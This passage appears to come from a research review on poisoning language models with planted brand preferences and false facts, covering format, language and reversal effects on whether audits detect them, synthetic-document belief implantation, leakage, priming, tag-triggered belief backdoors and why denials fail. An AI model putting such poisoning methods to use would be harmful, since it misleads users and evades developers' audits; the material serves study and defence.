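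However, Anthropic measured that reduction without the inoculation prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out, based on seven inoculation set-ups, that adding a prompt during training also makes the training data less like the test, which can lower the measured misbehaviour even if the model has learned just as much of it. A developer can check for this by repeating the test with the training prompt, its negation and a few prompts of similar form, and comparing the answers with those of a model that never saw the bad data.

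## A planted brand preference: the question's format, language and direction

In the insecure-code experiments, asking the model to write its answer inside a Python string brought back misbehaviour that ordinary questions did not reveal. A planted claim has no such trigger, but a user's question can still differ from the planted text in format, language and the order in which it mentions things.

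*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on format. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company for a quality such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 of these as poison and kept the other 20 for testing.

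The researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's pretraining data included questions and answers about one pair of companies, written in one of three formats. The first format labeled the question "User" and the answer "Assistant", the second labeled them "Q" and "A", and the third used no labels. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

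The preference score is how often the model gives a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the two company names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5%, close to chance. With poison in the User/Assistant format at 0.1% of the training tokens, the score rose 19 points to 71.5%. The test questions were new, so the model had learned more than the 40 texts themselves, but the questions concerned the same two companies and had the same format as the poison.

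The table shows these shifts, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, with 0.1% poison.

| Parameters | Base model, range over the three formats | Fine-tuned, User/Assistant poison | Fine-tuned, Q/A poison | Fine-tuned, unlabelled poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +17.7 to +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +19.2 to +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.5 to +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
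| 709 million | +17.4 to +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +18.2 to +19.3 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

In the base models, the shift seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data, as with the backdoor learned from 250 documents. The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate a larger model was trained on more poison. At a rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 18.6 points. At a rate of only 0.01%, the largest model was trained on about 5.2 million, and its preference shifted by 18.7 points. Ten times as much poison raised the largest model's shift only to 19.0 points.

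More repetition evidently stops helping at some point. If a typical poisoned text has about 50 tokens, the largest model was trained on each of its 40 texts more than 20,000 times at the highest rate. It still preferred the competitor in over a quarter of test comparisons. A greater variety of documents might have worked better, as it does for planting false facts about baking.

After fine-tuning, the amount of poison hardly mattered. The largest model's shift was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. These small shifts may not reflect a real effect, because all three come from comparisons with the same clean model. If that model happened to score a little low, all three shifts would be too high.

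### Two changes at once

Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison and each fine-tuned model through the chat template, so both the weights and the format of the question changed between the two tests. The results therefore don't establish that fine-tuning removed the preference from the larger models. The preference may be gone, or it may be dormant, tied to a format that the template doesn't resemble. If it is dormant, a question in the right format would bring it back.

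Format alone doesn't explain which poison keeps the largest effect. If it did, the effect would be largest for text with User and Assistant labels, which most resembles the chat template, and smallest for unlabelled text, which resembles it least. The results for the largest model fit this order, with shifts of 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points from the closest format to the furthest. In the smallest model the order is exactly the opposite, and unlabelled text also kept the largest effect at 150 million parameters.

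If fine-tuning simply erased the preference, the format of the poison should make no difference. The results are closer to this, since the three formats differ by at most about three points at any model size after fine-tuning. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences this small could easily be noise, as could the reversed order in the smallest model. Small models may distinguish less sharply between formats, so that a preference learned in one carries over to the others, but the experiment can't confirm this.

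The decline with model size is larger and more regular, but it is consistent with either explanation. Larger models may tie the preference more closely to its format, or the same fine-tuning may change their preferences more thoroughly.

To separate the two causes, one would have to test both sets of weights in both formats. For unlabelled poison in the largest model, the comparison looks like this:

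| | Question in the poison's format | Question in the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +18.2 | not measured |
| Fine-tuned model | not measured | −0.3 |

Write Δ(*w*, *f*) for the shift with weights *w* and question format *f*. The total drop of 18.5 points then splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta(\text{base, poison}) - \Delta(\text{tuned, chat}) = \; & [\Delta(\text{base, poison}) - \Delta(\text{tuned, poison})] \\ + \; & [\Delta(\text{tuned, poison}) - \Delta(\text{tuned, chat})]\end{aligned}$$

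The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning with the format held fixed, and the second is the effect of the format with the weights held fixed. If the fine-tuned model still shows a 17-point shift in the poison's format, fine-tuning accounts for only 1.2 points of the drop and the format for 17.3. If it shows a 1-point shift, fine-tuning accounts for 17.2 points and the format for 1.3.

One can also split the drop using the other empty cell, the base model with the chat template. If the two splits disagree, the format matters more for one set of weights than for the other. This cell is harder to interpret because the base model wasn't trained on the template, so a small shift might mean only that the markup disrupts the model's output. Hu and colleagues suspected something similar when their backdoor worked better after clean fine-tuning than before it.

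A cleaner test of format would leave out fine-tuning. One could take a base model trained on poison without Q and A labels, ask it the test questions with those labels, and then test the other combinations of labelled and unlabelled poison and questions. Each combination needs its own clean model for comparison, since the format may also affect a model trained without poison.

Testing the fine-tuned model in the poison's format would be the most useful of the missing measurements for someone auditing a finished product. A large shift there would mean that the model still has the preference and the usual test through the chat template misses it. The preference could then appear if an application sent the model plain text to continue, or perhaps if a user pasted in a forum discussion.

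All these scores record only which of two answers is more probable, so a 19-point shift doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers Citroën or show whether it would recommend one to someone who asked which car to buy.

### Beliefs that survived a change of template

An earlier experiment found more persistence. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson printers, and 50 false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each preference or comparison, they used 40 questions for training and 10 for testing. As in the later study, the researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, one that fitted the planted belief and one that didn't.

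After SFT and then preference training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and gave invented areas for both states. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size, although their smallest model was almost as large as the ones in which Graf and colleagues found that the preference had nearly disappeared.

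The amount of poison doesn't seem to explain the difference. If Zhang and colleagues divided their poison evenly among the 100 beliefs, each belief received about a million tokens. At the highest poisoning rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies, yet it kept less of the effect.

Format may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations in the chat templates of five existing models, and later fine-tuned with a different template. Seeing a claim in several templates could teach a model that the template is irrelevant, which is harder to learn from a single format. However, the two teams also used different fine-tuning data, and neither varied the number of formats. Zhang and colleagues published only sample outputs from their base models in this experiment, so readers can't calculate how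 much of the effect fine-tuning removed.

Rewording a question within the same format seems to matter less, at least for well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with one question worded much like the article and another worded more naturally. They found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. But most of these facts probably appeared in the training data in many different wordings, unlike a claim that someone has planted in 40 short texts.

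### A false claim in another language

A question in another language may share almost no words with the poisoned text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 simple questions, such as what hockey players hit. Some texts gave the right answer, a puck, and others gave a wrong one, a ball. The texts imitated encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and other styles.

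When 10% of these texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate was 27–33% when half were false, and over 55% when at least 90% were. The abstract also gives over 55% for half-false text, but the detailed results don't support this. These shares of false text aren't comparable to the 0.1% in the brand experiments, because in this stage the models were trained only on texts about the chosen questions.

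Churina and colleagues then asked the same questions in Russian, translated by a native speaker. As training on the poisoned data went on, correct answers became rarer in both languages. In English, the models increasingly gave the planted answer instead, while in Russian they more often gave an answer that was neither correct nor the planted one.

The damage an auditor finds in Russian therefore depends on how the answers are scored. The number of correct answers falls, but the planted falsehood appears less often than in English, so an auditor who searches only for it could think the Russian answers are safer than they are.

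Some of the Russian errors may be unrelated to the falsehoods. Long training on a narrow set of English texts can damage a model's Russian in general, and the poisoned models also became much worse at an English test of common sense. Models trained on true text declined only modestly on that test, so the false texts themselves caused some general damage. Isolating the effect of a particular falsehood in Russian would require testing a matched control model, trained on the true English versions, with the same Russian questions.

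Research on ordinary facts suggests why a claim learned in one language may not appear in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers further trained an English base model on Persian text. They removed every mention of the facts' subjects from that text so the model could not learn the facts there, and they tested it with tempting wrong options to make guessing harder. Only a small share of what the model had learned in English appeared in Persian. Apparent transfer between languages may therefore come partly from related text in the second language. A false claim planted only in English lacks that support, though its subject may still be well known in Persian.

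Results on whether backdoors transfer between languages are at opposite extremes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an earlier study of BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o in which poisoning one or two languages created a backdoor that worked in more than ten others, generally over 90% of the time. In a simplified repetition with three models, the attack never worked in an unpoisoned language in any of 24 combinations. Each language had 300 test samples, so a true success rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one success in each combination.

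A likely reason is that the models differ in how well they connect languages. In the earlier study, transfer increased substantially as BLOOM grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and more capable models were generally more susceptible. If this holds for false claims too, the weak transfer that Churina and colleagues found in small models would underestimate the risk in a large commercial model. They tested only one other language and no model above 7 billion parameters. A backdoor also differs from a claim about the world, because a trigger string can stay the same in every language but a claim has to be reworded.

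Until someone repeats these experiments on recent large models, an auditor can't assume that testing in English is enough. A claim planted in Russian might rarely appear in English answers, even if it appeared in most Russian ones.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

A question can also reverse the order in which the training data states a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The models could then answer new questions, as long as the questions followed the trained order.

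| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The figure for names first is lower partly because of the scoring, since a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. More data, larger models and additional facts stated in both orders did not help with the reverse questions.

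Given the description, the models also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. So even comparing probabilities with those of a matched control might find nothing in the reverse direction.

A model with consistent probabilities could not behave this way. Suppose there are 100 equally likely names, and that training raises the probability of the description to 90% after Hawthorne's name and leaves it at 0.1% after each of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of Hawthorne after the description:

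$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90$$

The models in the experiment stayed near 1%, the rate expected from random guessing. Berglund and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the way each training step improves the prediction of what comes next. The model has to predict the composition after "Uriah Hawthorne is", so training stores information about the composition with the name. That step doesn't require the model to predict the name from the composition.

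When the fact is in the prompt, models can reverse it easily. An assistant that finds the planted text through a web search could therefore answer a reverse question that it couldn't answer from its weights alone.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B in a statement doesn't always give an equivalent one. The correct reversal of "Citroën is better than Renault" is "Renault is worse than Citroën", while exchanging only the names gives the opposite claim. A tester who overlooked this would record a failure to generalise when a model correctly declined to conclude that Renault is better.

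The brand experiments didn't test direction in this sense, because their test questions, like the poison, generally named both companies. Many people would ask which make of car is the most comfortable, without naming any. If the poison consisted only of sentences such as "Citroën makes comfortable cars", the reversal curse suggests that the model might not name Citroën in reply. Poison in question-and-answer form avoids part of the problem, because the question mentions comfort before the answer names the company.

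### Reversal in newer models

Newer models do much better on reverse questions about real facts. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them. When they named one of these parents and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-5. Among facts it could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order in Wikipedia and 74% when the question reversed it. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

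These two tests used different kinds of facts, so they don't measure progress precisely. More importantly, nobody outside the companies knows the order in which each fact appeared in the training data. A well-known fact usually appears in both orders somewhere on the web, and a model trained on both doesn't have to reverse anything. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model can reverse a planted claim that appears in only one order.

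In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this case by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the 2023 experiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed on reverse questions, even with 16 attempts per question. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report near-zero success for a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, trained only on facts in one order, although a different training mixture raised this to 50%.

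Chaudhry and colleagues then trained Gemini to reason about what it had learned. This helped because the model could propose a name, recall that person's description, and check whether it matched the question. Every step used the trained direction, so the improvement did not come from learning to reverse facts. The method often failed because the model sometimes misjudged what it recalled and still had to think of the right name, even after training on examples that made it produce random names from the dataset. With a single attempt, its accuracy stayed low, well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt.

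Guessing and checking should work better when there are few candidates. A reasoning model asked to name the most comfortable make of car can go through a dozen manufacturers and recall what it has learned about each. It could then recall a planted claim about Citroën that a quick answer to the same question would not contain. This is an inference from the celebrity experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on a planted brand preference.

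Multiple-choice questions may work for a similar reason. When the answer was among the options, Calderon and colleagues found reverse questions easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But an option also supplies the name, which lets a model check the fact in the direction it learned, so the result doesn't show that the models store anything in reverse. Either way, multiple-choice questions are useful to an auditor who already suspects a planted claim, because they may reveal it when open questions don't.

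Experiments on how models store facts support the more cautious reading. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that produce correct reverse answers. These methods worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the first item from the second, and the models then appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. This could also affect repairs. If a developer trains a model to stop naming Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, the model may still list the piece when someone asks what Hawthorne wrote.

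## A false baking temperature: facts that spread too little or too far

A question can also differ from the planted text in its subject. Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. If a model has learned from its training text that the standard is 450°F, the wrong number should appear when someone asks for the temperature, a recipe, or software that controls an oven, but not when someone asks for a wedding speech. An injected fact can spread too little, failing to change answers it should affect, or too far, changing unrelated answers.

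Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured both for 24 false facts, including this baking temperature. In most experiments they planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, through synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treat the fact as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Safety researchers use this method to give models known false beliefs for experiments. "Belief" here means only that a model answers and acts as if the claim were true. The results also show what a false claim could do if an attacker spread it through many documents.

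The standard set for one fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. False answers usually began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the 250 that planted a backdoor. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a rare trigger string has no earlier associations, while a false fact has to replace what the model has already learned.

### Three tests of reach

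Each test of reach involved the planted fact only indirectly. In the first, the model had to complete a practical task where the fact mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. In the second, it had to answer a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it had to roughly estimate a quantity that would be different if the fact were true, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

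Slocum and colleagues used another model to classify each answer as fitting the false version of the world or the true one, and left out answers that clearly fitted neither. Their scores can therefore be higher than the rate at which the false fact surfaces across all answers. If 30 answers out of 100 follow the false fact, 10 follow the true one and 60 are ambiguous, the score is 75%, but a user would see the false fact in only 30% of answers. The gap is probably largest for the rough estimates, where an answer can easily avoid the subject.

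They sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | After training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | High scores, but the original model already leaned towards the false versions |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | High scores, and the belief mostly withstood challenges |
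| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | High scores, and the belief mostly withstood challenges |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Lower scores in practical tasks, and the belief often gave way to criticism |

The high scores in the first row are weak evidence that training had much effect. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version of each was that it never happened. A model with no information about an event would assign the false version a higher probability even without this training.

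They also compared the documents with two other ways of changing what a model says. One was a system prompt that presented the false fact as convincingly as possible. Prompted models used the fact widely in all three tests, except for egregious facts in practical tasks. But they often dropped it when the researchers told them that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense. For example, Kansas voters rejected a 2022 amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Under this instruction, the prompted model correctly said that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

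The other method was direct editing, which changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer. For example, "optimal temperature for cake baking" would lead to 450°F. The method did poorly in every test, often planting one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest. It works on short statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single sentences. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, while longer ones obscured the association being edited. Adding more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help.

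### Varied documents and remote questions

How far the false fact spread depended mainly on how varied the documents were. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description of the false fact. Greater variety made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how often they used the fact in remote contexts.

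Two models could therefore give the same answers to every direct question about baking temperatures, while only one writes dangerous settings into the oven's software. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap in their guessing game, which used much simpler training text.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact into its existing knowledge. A simpler explanation is that varied documents cover more topics. If some of them discuss bakery safety, the model can answer a question about it without having to infer anything. In backdoor terms, variety may widen the distribution of poisoned samples *P* until it overlaps with the deployment queries *Q*. One could test which explanation is right by removing every document about bakery safety before training and then asking the model about it. Some of the results favour integration, since the practical tasks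 looked very different from the documents and some of the estimates were several steps removed from the planted claim. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The documents that planted the false facts were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. Churina and colleagues had found much weaker transfer to Russian in models with at most 7 billion parameters. The result from Slocum and colleagues fits the idea that larger models connect languages better, although they also used far more varied text.

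### A law of gravity that holds only in some questions

Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but Slocum and colleagues tested a model trained on documents that said it weakens with the cube. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the same law, the model identified the law as false.

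It is hard to say whether this model believes in inverse-cube gravity. The chance that it states the false law, *a*(*x*), is high for a physics problem and low for a request to criticise a text. The correct law is evidently still in the weights, and the model is more likely to state it when the prompt presupposes an error. An auditor would therefore report a serious fault after testing only physics problems, but would miss it after testing only requests for criticism.

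When the planted facts were more plausible, the request for criticism usually failed to make the models find the falsehood, even though the prompt stated that there was one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also notes that document training sometimes fails to implant a belief, particularly an implausible one. It argues that whether a belief changes with the context probably depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. If so, gravity is a bad subject for planting a stable falsehood because so much else the model knows depends on the correct law.

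Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about possible contradictions. Longer reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the model gave the false answer. The model started with one version of a fact and switched to the other in at most about 10% of cases.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. The models gave the planted answer much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But a search result with the false account swayed the original model to a similar degree, so the result shows how strongly models follow their sources rather than that they recognise the truth. A planted fact could therefore stay dormant in an assistant that looks things up, then surface when the same model runs without search.

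### Relyvrio in answers about something else

The opposite failure is leakage. One of the planted facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it amid controversy, and its maker later withdrew it. In the false version, the drug had excellent trial results and a unanimous vote in its favor. Slocum and colleagues then asked three sets of questions that did not mention the drug.

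| Set of questions | Example | How Relyvrio came up |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | How does the FDA assess drugs for rare neurological diseases? | As a recent example, with invented trial results |
| Distantly related | What should someone consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy? | As a treatment that calls for careful policy |
| Unrelated, with tempting words | How can a novelist make committee votes emotionally moving? | In a scene where a character reads the drug's trial results |

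They counted any mention of the drug or the vote, whether or not the answer repeated the falsehood. This measures salience, the tendency to bring up planted material where it isn't relevant, rather than belief. A mention can be reasonable in the first set, so the relevant measure is how much more often the trained model mentions the drug than the original model does. Training only on documents about the planted fact produced a large increase, which extended to distantly related questions.

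The boundary between reach and leakage is partly a matter of judgement. Another planted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for an estimate of tuition income from graduate programmes in psychology and finance, the model cited invented brain scans of traders. This counts as successful reach, because such a discovery could increase demand for these programmes, but a reader might still find the brain scans as out of place as a drug in career advice. A sensible test is whether the best answer would change if the planted claim were true.

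Narrow training makes a fact salient because every training document is about the same thing. A model can predict these documents well by giving Relyvrio a high probability everywhere, and nothing in the data penalises this. The effect also appears in the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on ordinary web text unrelated to the planted facts, and compared its activations from before and after training. The average difference pointed to words from the planted subject, and adding more of this difference made the model write text like its training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines such traces for an overlapping set of facts, including the cake and the drug.

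Two changes to the training data reduced the leakage. The first added an equal number of ordinary web documents, which show the model many contexts where Relyvrio doesn't come up. The second put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document and none of the web documents. The researchers masked the marker during training, so the model learned to predict the text after it but not to produce it. The model could then learn the claim while tying its tendency to mention the drug to the marker, which users never type.

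The same mechanism let harmless conversations hide misbehaviour behind a coding cue, but here the researchers chose the cue on purpose. Both parts seem necessary. The marker without the web text left more leakage, and training the model to produce the marker weakened the planted belief. With both, mentions became much rarer, especially on more distant questions, but the models still brought up the planted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did. Using 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 also greatly reduced salience, but it weakened the belief too. As with a backdoor that misfires on ordinary queries, the remaining leaks still matter. So few users ask about ALS drugs that even rare leaks can outnumber the relevant mentions.

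Leakage is useful to an auditor because it can reveal a planted fact that nobody thought to ask about. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told the information was true, so their answers reflected what was salient rather than any recognition that the fact was false. Asking about "surprising beliefs" worked better because the synthetic documents used words that express surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, which may not be true of the documents in a real attack.

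### What predicts how far a claim spreads

The original model's probabilities partly predict which false claims it will adopt after training. Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with the true and false versions of each fact as the two options, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. An S-shaped curve fitted to these values predicted how strongly the trained model would follow the false fact, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests (*r*² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the outcome less well.

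Part of this relationship would exist without any training, because the curve predicts the final score rather than the increase, and a model that is already likely to favour a false claim starts with a higher score. With only 24 facts, the 0.6 is a rough figure. The relationship still suggests that an auditor with limited time should look first for falsehoods that a clean model would rate as plausible.

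Surprise seems to have the opposite effect on leakage. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single new text affects unrelated answers. After training on a text claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next.

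They wrote 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" and "electrician", and trained a fresh copy of a model on each. For a keyword *k* and a set of test phrases *t* on the same theme, such as colours, the priming score is the average factor by which training multiplied the keyword's probability:

$$\text{priming} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid t)}\right]$$

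The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and weak above that. The pattern held for models from three families, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. A text about a colour had much less effect on questions about countries or jobs than on questions about colours.

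A word can have a high score and still appear rarely. If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.01% to 1%, the score is 100, but 99 answers out of 100 still name another colour. A few test phrases where the keyword was almost impossible before training can also dominate the average.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the surprise causes the priming. They rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less unexpected but kept the claim. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama models, although the models still learned the original text. In a separate experiment, they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes during training. This reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, and the model still largely retained the text.

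Nobody knows why this happens. One possible explanation is that a surprising word requires a bigger change to the weights, which then affects other contexts. Priming did increase with how well the model had memorised the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

Surprising claims can also last longer. In an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues inserted texts into the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Traces of claims that contradicted common knowledge remained after 10,000 further training steps, while the model forgot unremarkable and scrambled versions of the same texts faster. After training on a text that dated the appearance of mammals to 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for how fast they run.

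These results suggest that an implausible claim could have little influence on the answers it should change while also affecting some that it shouldn't. The comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues measured the plausibility of a whole claim and trained on thousands of documents, while Sun and colleagues measured how unexpected one word was and trained on a single text. A true statement can end in a surprising word, so the two measures can differ.

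### Facts that hold only when the prompt states them

The marker in front of the Relyvrio documents controlled when the model brought up a fact. A prompt can also determine which false fact a model acts on. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to study how models behave under false beliefs without a separate training run for each belief. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they stated its fact inside a special tag. They then tested the model by putting a new false fact in the tag and asking related questions.

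The experiment measured how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model had evidently learned something close to a general rule that whatever appears in the tag is true. Such a rule is a backdoor because anyone can later put a false fact in the tag. A direct probe without the tag would find none of these false facts, because the weights don't contain them.

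Confining the rule to the tag required extra training data. When the prompt had no tag, models trained on the documents alone had a leakage rate of at least 56%, compared with 10% for models trained on a single fact in the usual way. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests with the original model's answers, some without a tag, some with an empty tag and some with an irrelevant fact in the tag. These examples of normal behaviour were needed to show the model where the rule stopped applying, like the refusals that kept a backdoor from firing on untriggered requests.

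These beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single fact. After two objections from the user, the model still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but models trained on a single fact held to theirs more often in a similar test. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time. It did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the prompt openly, as any assistant might.

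Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. They used a tool that translates activations into likely words and counted words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". False facts in the tag produced many such words in the original model and almost none in the trained one. But the count also fell by about 80% for false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The training seems to have weakened this signal in general, so its absence is less convincing evidence that the model believes the tagged facts.

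Training on a single fact caused broader leakage. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite or the Ondari River, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. In 25 models that had each learned one false fact from documents, the average was 34.3%, although their confidence in things that do exist hardly changed. The model trained on many tagged facts reached only 11.6%. Confident documents about things that don't exist apparently make a model more likely to rate other unfamiliar names as real, and a test for the planted claim alone would miss this.

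### Documents that deny their own claim

A developer who finds false documents might label them instead of deleting them. Slocum and colleagues tried this by starting every synthetic document with a warning that it was false. The warning weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but they still learned the claims.

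In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) used more extensive denials and more absurd claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They trained Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, on documents about six such claims and asked it 50 questions about each.

| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
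| Training on documents that assert the claim | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with denials before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also explain what really happened | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence, for two claims | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with denials in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The model understands the denials when it reads them in a prompt, but training on the same text has almost the opposite effect. The result depends on where the denial appears. Training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" teaches the model that he didn't win. But if a document says that he won and a separate sentence calls this false, the model learns that he won, even when such denials surround every sentence that mentions the claim. Labeling the claim as fictional or as having a 3% chance of being true didn't prevent this either.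 In a smaller model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% with each kind of label.

The 7% in the table came from an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked open questions, but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Repeating the denial had led the model to associate the man with dentistry without believing he was a dentist. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training objective, the rate fell to 1.6%.

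A model can learn the denials properly, but further training can undo this. For a claim about a volcanic eruption, Mayne and colleagues added training examples in which the model denied the claim in conversation. The model then predicted the documents as well as before while treating the claim as false. When they removed these examples and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. They conclude that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, but they leave open why.

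Two other experiments suggest ways to reduce the damage from false text. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer acted on the facts. Mayne and colleagues report that, in a short experiment, describing the claim in the user's message before each document kept the model from believing it. Both approaches resemble inoculation prompting and may share its weakness, which is that a similar prompt later brings the falsehood back.

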